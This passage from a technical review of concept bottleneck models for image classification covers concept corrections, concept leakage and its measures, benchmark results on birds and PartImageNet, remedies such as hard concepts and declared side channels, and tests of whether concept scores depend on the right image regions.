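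Koh and colleagues tested interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. For the knee X-rays, they corrected concepts in order of how much each correction had helped on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct, as its training would suggest. Replacing the three-layer head with a linear one made corrections less effective. They could not explain this result, which is a drawback for anyone who prefers linear heads because they are easy to read.

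For the birds, the researchers corrected related concepts in groups, because a person who can see the wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour. They chose the groups in random order and had to correct several to get a large gain. These tests are optimistic because they assume an expert who never makes a mistake, and because the corrections come from the majority votes, so each one also reveals something about the species.

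### Why a correction can make things worse

Two errors can cancel each other out, so accurately correcting only one can make the prediction wrong, even when the head is reasonable. Suppose a Le Conte's sparrow has a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and an unusually white throat, but the encoder detects only the eyebrow. With the weights above, the total is −1.0, and the prediction is right. Correcting only the throat raises the total to +0.5, which makes the prediction wrong. Correcting the chest as well lowers it to −1.5, and the prediction is right again.

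Correcting a concept score can also make predictions worse when the score doesn't measure the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which put much more weight on the grade than on the concepts. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error, because the head had learned to use different numbers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance for a model that learns its concepts without human labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections. A model that passes each concept to its head as a yes or no improved from 86.8% to 89.3%, likely because the head had always received the same kind of values as the corrections.

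A side channel creates a further problem, because a correction changes the concept but leaves the side channel as it was. The head may then receive a combination that never occurred in training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study such models in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Let ĉ be the predicted concepts, r the content of the side channel, and ĉ^(S) the concepts after someone has corrected those in a set S. The harm from correcting S is the average change in the loss:

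$$\eta(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y(g(\hat c^{(S)}, r), y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y(g(\hat c, r), y)\right]$$

Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 made the predictions worse, increasing the loss by 0.0198 on average. When the models were trained to predict well from fully corrected concepts, correcting all 50 slightly decreased the loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections.

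This matters because people are unlikely to check all 50 concepts for every photograph. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training whenever correcting one more concept increased the loss. The share of correction orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

### Does the list determine the answer?

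A list of concepts is complete if their values determine the target. If two equally common species have the same concept values, even a perfect encoder and head can classify only half of their photographs correctly.

The original knee data had a similar gap because radiologists had recorded most of the findings only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee. The researchers who prepared the data replaced the missing values with zeros. This made the concept values indistinguishable for most knees with grades 0 and 1, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

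*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that the 112 bird concepts are complete by construction, because each species has its own combination. But this is true only of the majority-vote labels. For *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each photograph's original labels for the same 112 attributes. The best classifier identified species with only 37.5% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the joint model of Koh and colleagues, which works from pixels. The original labels contain mistakes, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but the gap is too large to credit the joint model's accuracy to the named attributes without further checks.

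Saralajew and colleagues also found that the majority votes match the labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A concept error of 3% therefore doesn't show that a model detects each attribute in the photograph. A model that agrees so closely with the votes must often predict what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. The question of grounding is whether a concept score depends on the right evidence.

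Researchers often remove concepts on purpose to study incomplete lists. A common version of the bird task keeps 7 of the 28 concept groups, which leaves 22 concepts. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the seven groups are bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, tail pattern, wing shape and breast colour. The model still has to distinguish all 200 species, but without concepts for the bird's size or wing colour.

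*CI-CBM* (2026), which describes a model that learns new classes in stages, reports that keeping only a quarter of the concepts reduced accuracy by less than 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, and 2.1 points on the TinyImageNet photographs. Many of the concepts may have been redundant, but the remaining scores may also have carried information beyond what their names describe. The explanations also changed, because the model relied on related attributes when one that defines a class was missing.

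A side channel can supply information missing from the list of concepts, but Koh and colleagues warn that nobody can then cleanly change a single concept, because the side channel may also carry information about that concept.

### Choices that researchers still dispute

Knab and colleagues find that most of the models they reviewed use continuous concept scores and a linear head, but that there is no agreement that these are the best choices, and that no training method dominates.

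| Choice | Options | Main trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a concept score | Continuous score, yes or no, or a probability distribution | Continuous scores are easier to train but more prone to leakage. Yes-or-no values suit logical rules but can be too rigid. Distributions express uncertainty but need more computation. |
| Training | Independent, sequential or joint | Joint training lets the parts adapt to each other but can cause leakage. Independent training suits corrections but needs concept labels for both parts. |
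| Source of the concepts | Human labels, a pretrained vision-language model, or discovery from data | Human labels are expensive. Pretrained models must already know the concepts. Discovery can produce thousands of features. |
| Keeping explanations short | Few active concepts, or few non-zero weights in the head | Researchers have made few systematic comparisons. |

These disputes are hard to settle because the field has no standard test of whether concepts are grounded or useful. Papers often compare accuracy without accounting for how many concepts each model uses, which favours long lists that are harder to read. More than 80% of the papers Knab and colleagues surveyed deal only with images. They also found few user studies, and those often tested whether the concept names made sense to people instead of whether the explanations helped them make decisions.

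### Do concept explanations help people decide?

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested corrections made by people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. Those who corrected concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not.

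Where the doctors corrected no concepts, they agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images, more often than its accuracy justified. Where they corrected concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis on 65.6%. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions help people to calibrate their trust. But the doctors may have edited the concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people without professional experience play blackjack with a model's advice. Players who saw the concepts chose the correct move more often than those who saw only the advice (91.0% against 84.6% with an accurate model, and 81.4% against 78.1% with a less accurate one). Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further. In most cases, people's edits made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's predictions, whereas the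 simulated corrections of Koh and colleagues did.

Bogani and colleagues ran larger studies, with 705 people in total. One group sorted emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and another told the two sparrow species apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model got eight of them right. The table shows how often people were right with different kinds of support.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
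|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant differences between them. But concepts seemed to protect people from the model's mistakes. When its label was wrong, people answered correctly 68% of the time with concepts shown, compared with 55% with the label alone. For the sparrows, people did significantly better with concepts than without support, but not significantly better than with the label alone.

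About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. People who edit may simply be more attentive, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding people who never edited made no comparable difference for the emails. They suspect that the benefit depends on an unfamiliar task and on concepts that are easy to check. People changed 33% of the wrong concepts for the sparrows but only 22% for the emails, where they had to judge vaguer qualities such as time pressure.

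The sparrow study also tested the concepts under favourable conditions. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts and, after checking the labels by hand, chose photographs in which all six were visible. The standard bird model has 112 concepts, many of them hidden in any given photograph, and Furby and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred to see no more than 32.

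## Concept scores that carry more information than their names say

Leakage is information that a concept score passes to the prediction head beyond the concept it is named for. Explanations and corrections both depend on the score for "striped chest" giving the head information only about stripes. A continuous score can violate this condition even when the model predicts every concept correctly.

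Suppose that half of all images show a certain concept, half have a positive label, and the two agree 80% of the time. The true concept then provides

$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the label. Now suppose an encoder gives the four kinds of image these scores:

| Concept | Label | Share of images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Negative | 40% | 0.1 |
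| Absent | Positive | 10% | 0.2 |
| Present | Negative | 10% | 0.8 |
| Present | Positive | 40% | 0.9 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "present", the concept accuracy is 100%. But each score occurs with only one label, so a flexible head can predict every label correctly. The score carries 1 bit of information about the label instead of 0.28, and the extra 0.72 bits are leakage. Someone reading the scores would probably interpret 0.8 and 0.9 as slightly different degrees of confidence.

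Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, make this comparison for every concept. Let c_i be the true value of concept i, ĉ_i its score, and H(y) the entropy of the target, which is the average number of bits needed to identify it. The concept-to-label leakage is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)}$$

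In the example H(y) is 1, so the leakage is 0.72. For leakage between concepts, they first scale the mutual information of two variables to a value ρ between 0 and 1, then compare the scores with the true concepts:

$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ \rho(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - \rho(c_i, c_j)\}$$

Some concepts occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat in birds, so a relationship between their scores counts as extra information only to the extent that it is stronger than the true relationship between the concepts.

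The staircase lamp can show both kinds of leakage at their maximum. Let the concepts be "upper switch up" and "lower switch up", and let the head be linear. With true values, such a head can't represent the rule that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. With the following scores it can:

| Upper switch | Lower switch | Upper score | Lower score | Sum | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Off |
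| Down | Up | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | On |
| Up | Down | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | On |
| Up | Up | 1 | 1 | 2 | Off |

The head predicts "on" whenever the sum of the two scores is below 0.7. Both concepts are 100% accurate at a threshold of 0.5. Knowing one switch's true position doesn't help predict the lamp or the other switch, but each score takes a different value for each of the four combinations of positions, so either score alone determines both switches and the lamp. Both leakage measures therefore equal 1. If a user replaces the scores with the true values, 0 and 1, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head gets three of the four combinations wrong.

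### Equal accuracy, different leakage

Researchers identified the problem soon after concept bottleneck models became popular. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) mapped the pixels behind concept scores and found that an accurate score can depend on features other than those of its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that a head can use continuous scores to get information about other concepts or the target. Havasi and colleagues (2022) linked leakage to concept lists that don't fully determine the target, and proposed passing only yes-or-no values to the head. These values are called hard concepts, and probabilities or other continuous scores are called soft concepts.

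To show that accuracy can't reveal leakage, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, trained on computer-generated images of simple shapes, both models predicted essentially all concepts and targets correctly. The researchers then gave each model's head the true concepts and compared it with a head trained on true concepts. The model with a concept-loss weight of 0.1 matched this reference, while the model with a weight of 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. The paper states no other difference between the two models.

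Across eight datasets, concept-to-label leakage correlated with this shortfall at values from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, with 0.72 for birds. For an older measure, which tests whether a network can predict one concept from the score of another, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Parisini and colleagues' measures stayed close to zero for hard models, as they should, but the older one did not.

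The shortfall is an imperfect standard because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a poor result after correction proves leakage in these models, but a good result does not rule it out. The correlations therefore show that the measures predict one harmful effect of leakage. They provide less evidence about leakage that does no visible harm in this test.

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes. The training may put too little weight on the concepts, the scores may have room for more information than yes-or-no labels need, or the concept list may be incomplete. The head may also be too simple for the true rule, as with the lamp. Raising the weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and at weights above about 10 the models often failed to learn the target properly.

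### A loss without a limit

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual training loss imposes no bottleneck. Minimizing the concept loss amounts to increasing the mutual information between each unit Z_j and its concept C_j, but no term in the loss penalizes other information in the unit. A unit that stores "striped chest" together with the colour of the sky can therefore have the same concept loss as one that stores only the stripes. If the colour of the sky helps to predict the species, joint training even favours keeping it.

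Their experiments support this argument. The researchers left some known properties of the images off the concept list and measured how much information the bottleneck carried about them beyond what the true concepts carried. In Shapes3D, a data set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a coloured room, the target was the object's shape. The bottleneck of an ordinary concept model removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted floor and wall colours, compared with 45.5% for a network trained without concepts.

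It also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which Almudévar and colleagues had chosen as a property irrelevant to the target. Training neither rewarded nor penalized keeping this information. Leakage can therefore occur even when it doesn't improve accuracy, and a complete concept list would not necessarily prevent it.

### Forty concepts for 158 classes

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) introduced a common set of tests for concept models. They trained three hard and three soft models with the same type of encoder on three sets of images, repeating each run three times. Besides accuracy and leakage, the benchmark measures whether a score depends on the right part of the image and whether the regions behind a concept look alike across images. It also checks whether each true concept corresponds to a single score and how few concepts account for most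 of the prediction. A separate group of tests covers models whose concepts have no labels.

The table shows how often the models predicted the right class.

| Images | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which name parts that many classes share. Even a predictor given the true concepts reaches only about 12% class accuracy. The hard models come close to this, and the soft models exceed it by about 60 percentage points. All six models predict the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy. Most of the soft models' class accuracy therefore can't come from whether the named parts are present.

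One would not expect such a large effect from the leakage scores alone. Alshami and colleagues report more leakage for soft models than for hard ones, and more on the two sets of part labels than on birds. But they note that even more might have been expected, and suggest that high concept accuracy limits the leakage. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since the perfectly accurate concept in the first example above leaks 0.72 bits.

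A better explanation is that the benchmark computes leakage for one concept at a time and then averages. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes log₂ 158, or about 7.3 bits. If each of 40 scores carries an extra 0.18 bits about the class, with no overlap between scores, together they identify the class. Yet each concept's leakage is only 0.18/7.3, or about 0.025, so the average is also about 0.025.

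Two scores can together leak the whole label even when neither leaks anything alone. Suppose half of the photographs with each label are bright. The last digit of one score records whether the photograph is bright, and the last digit of another records whether the brightness matches the label (bright and positive, or dark and negative). Neither digit alone is informative about the label, so the average leakage per score is zero, but a head that reads both digits can determine the label.

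Other measures assess the concepts jointly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes one that sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the target, weakest first. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, it trains one linear classifier to predict the target from the true values and another to predict it from the predicted scores. Leakage is present if the classifier trained on the scores predicts the target better. Because both classifiers are linear, this measure would detect the 40 small contributions but could miss the pair of digits.

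*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by subtracting the accuracy of the best predictor based on true concepts from the model's accuracy. For the soft models on PartImageNet, with the 12% predictor as the reference, the difference is about 59 to 63 points. The measure is easy to interpret, but it can't detect leakage when the true concepts already determine the target, because the best predictor is then 100% accurate and no model can exceed that. On the majority-vote bird labels, for example, the measure is zero however much the scores leak.

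More general estimates of leakage depend on the method used to compute them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage. The measure detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

### Shuffled labels

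A more direct test is to destroy the meaning of the concepts and see whether the model still works. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park randomly reassigned the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a lorry might receive the labels of a rose, but kept each image's correct class. The shuffled labels have the same frequencies and occur in the same combinations, but they are unrelated to the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts to make predictions should do no better than chance.

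Two models with yes-or-no concepts scored 1% on CIFAR-100, which is chance level. A third, which also models correlations between concepts, reached 5%. The label-free model kept 65.3% accuracy, about the same as with the real labels. This type of model gets its concept names from a language model and learns its scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well images and texts match. It then fits a linear head to the continuous scores.

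The model has 892 concept scores, each a weighted sum of features from a pretrained image network. Even if the weights are meaningless, 892 different sums can preserve most of the information in the features, and the head can learn the classes from them. The concept layer is trained without the class labels, so separating the two stages of training is not enough to prevent leakage from soft scores.

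The test shows only that the model doesn't need meaningful concepts, not whether it uses them when they are available. Park therefore also gave the true concept values to models trained on the real labels. The hard model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1%, while the label-free model's dropped sharply. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the label-free head relies on information outside the concept values.

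### Models that can bypass their concepts

Leakage measures are computed from the concept scores, so they can miss information that reaches the prediction without passing through those scores. The energy-based concept model, one design that Park describes, learns how well images, concepts and classes fit together and selects the combination that fits best. The image can therefore influence the choice of class directly, without extra information being encoded in the concepts. The model's concept scores could show little leakage even if its predictions hardly depended on them.

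On Shapes3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that this design's internal representation removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted colours, slightly more than an ordinary network's did. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model has no path that bypasses its concepts.

### What the remedies cost

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy, because a yes-or-no value has no room for extra information. They lower accuracy only slightly when the concepts nearly determine the target, but a great deal when they don't, as the results for birds and PartImageNet show. On Shapes3D, two hard models reached about 30% accuracy, compared with 100% for the soft one. Much of the lost accuracy had come from information other than the concepts.

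Rounded concept scores can still leak information if the encoder and head train together, because the encoder can learn to give a wrong yes or no when this helps the prediction. This may be how one of Park's models reached 5% on shuffled labels. Parisini and colleagues exclude this case by using the term "hard" only for models whose encoder and head train independently.

A low leakage score also depends on which labels are used as ground truth. With the majority-vote bird labels, an encoder that only recognizes the species and outputs that species' typical attributes has no measurable leakage.

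Almudévar and colleagues instead keep continuous scores and add an information penalty to the loss. It reduces the information that a unit holds about the image once its concept is known, I(Z_j; X | C_j). For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty becomes a squared distance, up to a constant factor:

$$\gamma \sum_j \left(f_j(x) - m_j\right)^2, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

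All images that show a striped chest are thus pushed towards the same score, whatever else they contain. The setting γ controls how strongly.

| Data | Omitted information in the bottleneck, without and with the strongest penalty | Accuracy, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |

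The penalty works well on simple images and much less well on photographs. On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty reduced the information about colours to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%. The measurement covered only colours, so the scores could still encode shape, which was the target.

In CBM-Bench, the model with this penalty still reached 72% on PartImageNet, about 60 points more than the true concepts allow, so the penalty evidently did not prevent leakage there. But Alshami and colleagues may not have found the best settings for the penalty. The model's concept accuracy on birds was only 72% in their experiments, compared with about 96% in those of Almudévar and colleagues.

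Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict the head instead. A designer specifies which concepts each class may depend on, and the network has no connections for the rest. They tested this on small pictures of clothing with a deliberately incomplete list of eight concepts. "Tops", for example, applies to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The true concepts allow 60% accuracy, but a standard soft model reached 91%. With the restricted head, accuracy fell to 57%, so the surplus disappeared even though the scores remained continuous.

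To recover the lost accuracy, they add a declared side channel, a separate set of unnamed units that feeds the head directly. During training they switch off the whole channel at random, which encourages the head to use the concepts where it can. They also measure how much of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts. Let v be the performance with a given set of inputs, c the concepts and s the side channel. The contribution of the concepts is the average of what they add on their own and what they add to the side channel:

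$$\phi_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(c) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(c,s) - v(s)\right]$$

The side channel's contribution φ_s has the same form, and the concepts' share is φ_c/(φ_c + φ_s). Suppose a model's accuracy is 10% with neither input, 60% with the concepts, 90% with the side channel and 92% with both. Then φ_c is 26, φ_s is 56, and the concepts' share is 32%. If accuracy with the side channel alone were only 30%, the share would be 68%, although the full model would be just as accurate. Kalampalikis and colleagues require a share above 50%.

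With the side channel, accuracy on clothing rose from 57% to 92%, close to the 93% of an ordinary network. On birds it rose from 71% to 73%. The side channel's output varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't tell apart, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can identify. This suggests that the channel mostly fills gaps in the concept list. Nobody can see why the model called something a shirt and not a T-shirt, but the designer knows that the unexplained part of the prediction comes through the side channel.

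### Can leakage be a good thing?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake and that the sensible goal is to control it. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need, so most real concept lists are incomplete. A model without leakage then can't use some of the information that predicts the target, and few people will accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability.

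The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Divide each concept's representation into a part C̄_i that changes when a user corrects the concept and a remainder R_i, and let R be all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

This means that the remainders keep everything in the image that helps to predict the target once the true concepts are known. The second condition, localization, is

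$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where −i stands for all the other concepts. The part that a user can change should contribute as much to the prediction as the true concept would. If the remainder already contained the concept, changing C̄_i would have little effect.

To encourage both sufficiency and localization, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the prediction error after setting every concept to its true value. This directly rewards sufficiency. Localization should follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept value that is already correct is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. The claim about localization is a hypothesis, but some evidence supports it. A network trained with the additional term and no concept loss still developed units that matched their assigned concepts fairly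 well, with an average AUC of about 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The main experiment uses birds with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed units and an additional loss term reached 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a separately trained leak-free model. Its concept scores were almost as good as the leak-free model's, and correcting them improved its predictions. Both models had linear heads, so Espinosa Zarlenga could also compare their weights. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species belonged to the same concepts in both models. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a model with the unnamed units but without the additional loss term shared only 2.01 with the leak-free one. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore questions why the leak-free model should be considered interpretable if the model with both the unnamed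 units and the loss term is not.

These results show that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless. The additional loss term also matters, because the same design without it used the concepts quite differently. But the large weights don't show how much of a prediction comes from the concepts, since 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The gap in accuracy is more informative. In at least a quarter of the photographs, the model with the unnamed units was right and the leak-free model was wrong, and a list of the first model's most important concepts is unlikely to explain those successes.

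The evidence on corrections is also weaker than it looks. The additional term trains the head for the case where a user has corrected every concept. The bird models of Verghese and colleagues were trained similarly, and correcting only some of their concepts still often made the predictions worse.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. This conflates explaining a bird's true species with explaining the model's prediction. A leak-free model with an incomplete list can't explain the true species of every bird, but its prediction depends only on its concept values, so two photographs with the same values always get the same prediction. Anyone can check this property, and leakage removes it, so the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable is falsifiable, at least in this sense.

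More seriously, the sufficiency condition does not distinguish good evidence from bad. If each species in the training data has its own kind of background, the background helps to predict the species, and the remainders must preserve it. The leakage then counts as benign even though the model will fail when the backgrounds change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks. This leaves out the main risk for people who use a bottleneck to check whether a model depends on shortcuts.

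The defence is much more convincing for a declared side channel, such as the 500 unnamed units, than for extra information hidden in a named score. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which a pathologist can see in a local tissue sample. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model might encode signs of this in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly erase that information. With a declared side channel, the doctor could correct the grade separately, or switch the channel off to see whether the recommendation changes.

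## Image regions: checking whether a concept score depends on the right evidence

A score for "red wing" is grounded only if it depends on the wing in the image. A leakage score can't test this, since even an encoder that only recognizes the species can have no measurable leakage. One way to check is to trace the "red wing" score back to the pixels with an attribution method and measure how much of the attribution falls inside a human-drawn outline of the wing.

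### The energy pointing game

The energy pointing game turns this check into a number. Let A be the attribution map for one concept on one image, and let A⁺ be the same map with negative values set to zero. The mask M is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside. The score is the share of positive attribution inside the region:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}$$

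Here is a map for a picture of 16 cells, with the four wing cells in bold:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{1} & 0 \\ 1 & \mathbf{2} & \mathbf{0} & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The positive values add up to 10, of which 6 lie on the wing, so the score is 60%. The −2, which is evidence against the concept, doesn't count. A map with the same value everywhere would score 25%, because the wing covers a quarter of the picture. A score of 25% would therefore be poor for the wing but excellent for an eye that covers 1% of the picture.

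### Accurate concepts, scattered attribution

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran an early check on bird models like those of Koh and colleagues. They inspected attribution maps visually and did not compute a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three attribution methods they tried. This happened with both joint and independent training. An independently trained encoder never receives the species as a target, so joint training can't be the only cause. The researchers also suspected that existing attribution methods might be unsuitable for concept models.

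Alshami and colleagues computed the energy pointing game for six models in their benchmark, CBM-Bench. On birds, five of the six models predicted concepts with 95% or 96% accuracy, but only 26% to 40% of the Grad-CAM attribution fell inside the marked region. The table gives the range across the six models for three attribution methods. The "even map" column is the average area of the marked regions, which is roughly the score of a map with the same value everywhere.

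| Images | Even map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 12% | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM does barely better than a uniform map, and gradient times input does no better. The scores on the bird dataset are better, but the test is easier because the outlines whose sizes Alshami and colleagues list for it are of whole birds, not of wings or beaks. A "wing colour" score that depended entirely on the beak would apparently still get full marks.

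### Bad model or bad map?

The result for birds depends heavily on the attribution method. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a much finer gradient map, roughly doubles the same models' scores. The methods also rank the models differently. On birds, the ranking by gradient times input has a correlation of −0.03 with each of the other two. The model with an information penalty comes last under both versions of Grad-CAM but ties for first under gradient times input. The rankings are more similar on PartImageNet, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.77, although six models are too few for a precise estimate.

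Some of the scores are low partly because the maps are coarse. In the image network used here, Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers about 2% of the picture. An eye in Pascal-Part covers about 0.3% on average. Even if all the attribution fell in the cell that contains the eye, the score would be only about 15%. This explanation works less well for birds, because a whole bird fills about six cells. Alshami and colleagues think the attributions are too broad and may also be consistently in the wrong place.

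Controls can help separate a bad model from a bad attribution method. The simplest is to compare the score with that of a map that weights every pixel equally. Another is to repeat the measurement on a network with random weights. If that network's maps score just as high, the score reflects the image rather than anything the model has learned. This second control matters most for guided Grad-CAM, because fine gradient maps tend to trace edges, and a bird in focus has more edges than a blurred background.

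A researcher can also try the attribution method on models trained with different combinations of concepts. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) provides images of playing cards on random backgrounds, with the coordinates of every card. The cards appear in random combinations in one version, while in another some cards occur in only one class, so a model can infer them from the rest of the hand. If the maps highlight the right card for a model trained on the first version but not for one trained on the second, the fault probably lies with the second model rather than the attribution method.

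Another control is to mask everything outside the map and check whether the model still recognizes the concept, as it should if the map shows the evidence for that concept. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to evaluate a model that produces its own concept maps with each prediction. The paper also reports how well the maps match outlines of 18 attributes in RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs. About 45% of the area the maps highlighted lay inside the outlines, compared with 39% for Grad-CAM on an earlier concept model. On a measure that also penalizes missing part of the outlined region, the new model did slightly worse, scoring 16.2% against 17.1%.

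The new maps did better when the images were masked, scoring 13.4% on a measure of how much masking raises the probability of the class, compared with 10.5% for the earlier model. But both the model and the type of map changed, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

### Covering or disturbing parts of the picture

Researchers can also test grounding without attribution by changing the image and checking whether the concept score changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) developed several such tests in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* The most intuitive one covers a region with a black patch. Covering the tail should change the score for "tail colour", but covering the head should not.

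A stricter test searches for the most damaging change outside the region. Let L_j be the region that shows concept j, and f_j(x) the model's score for that concept on image x. The test finds

$$\max_{x'}\ \left|f_j(x') - f_j(x)\right| \quad \text{such that } x' = x \text{ inside } L_j$$

and averages the result over the concepts. Raman and colleagues call this locality leakage, but it is not leakage in the sense of the previous section, because it does not involve the target.

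The strict test used simple synthetic images, in which each position holds a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so knowing the shape on the left doesn't help predict the one on the right. All models in the main experiment reached 100% concept accuracy. The table shows the average change in a concept score, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible change).

| Images | Model | Own region covered | Another region covered | Worst change outside the region |
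|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary concept model, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 | 1.000 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.724 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic concept model | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.635 |
| Birds | Ordinary concept model | 0.113 | 0.107 | Not tested |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | Ordinary concept model | 0.144 | 0.095 | Not tested |

In bird images, covering the relevant part changes a concept score barely more than covering an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. Even large patches had little effect on confident predictions about tails. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the tail from the head and body. They got similar results with patches of average colour instead of black.

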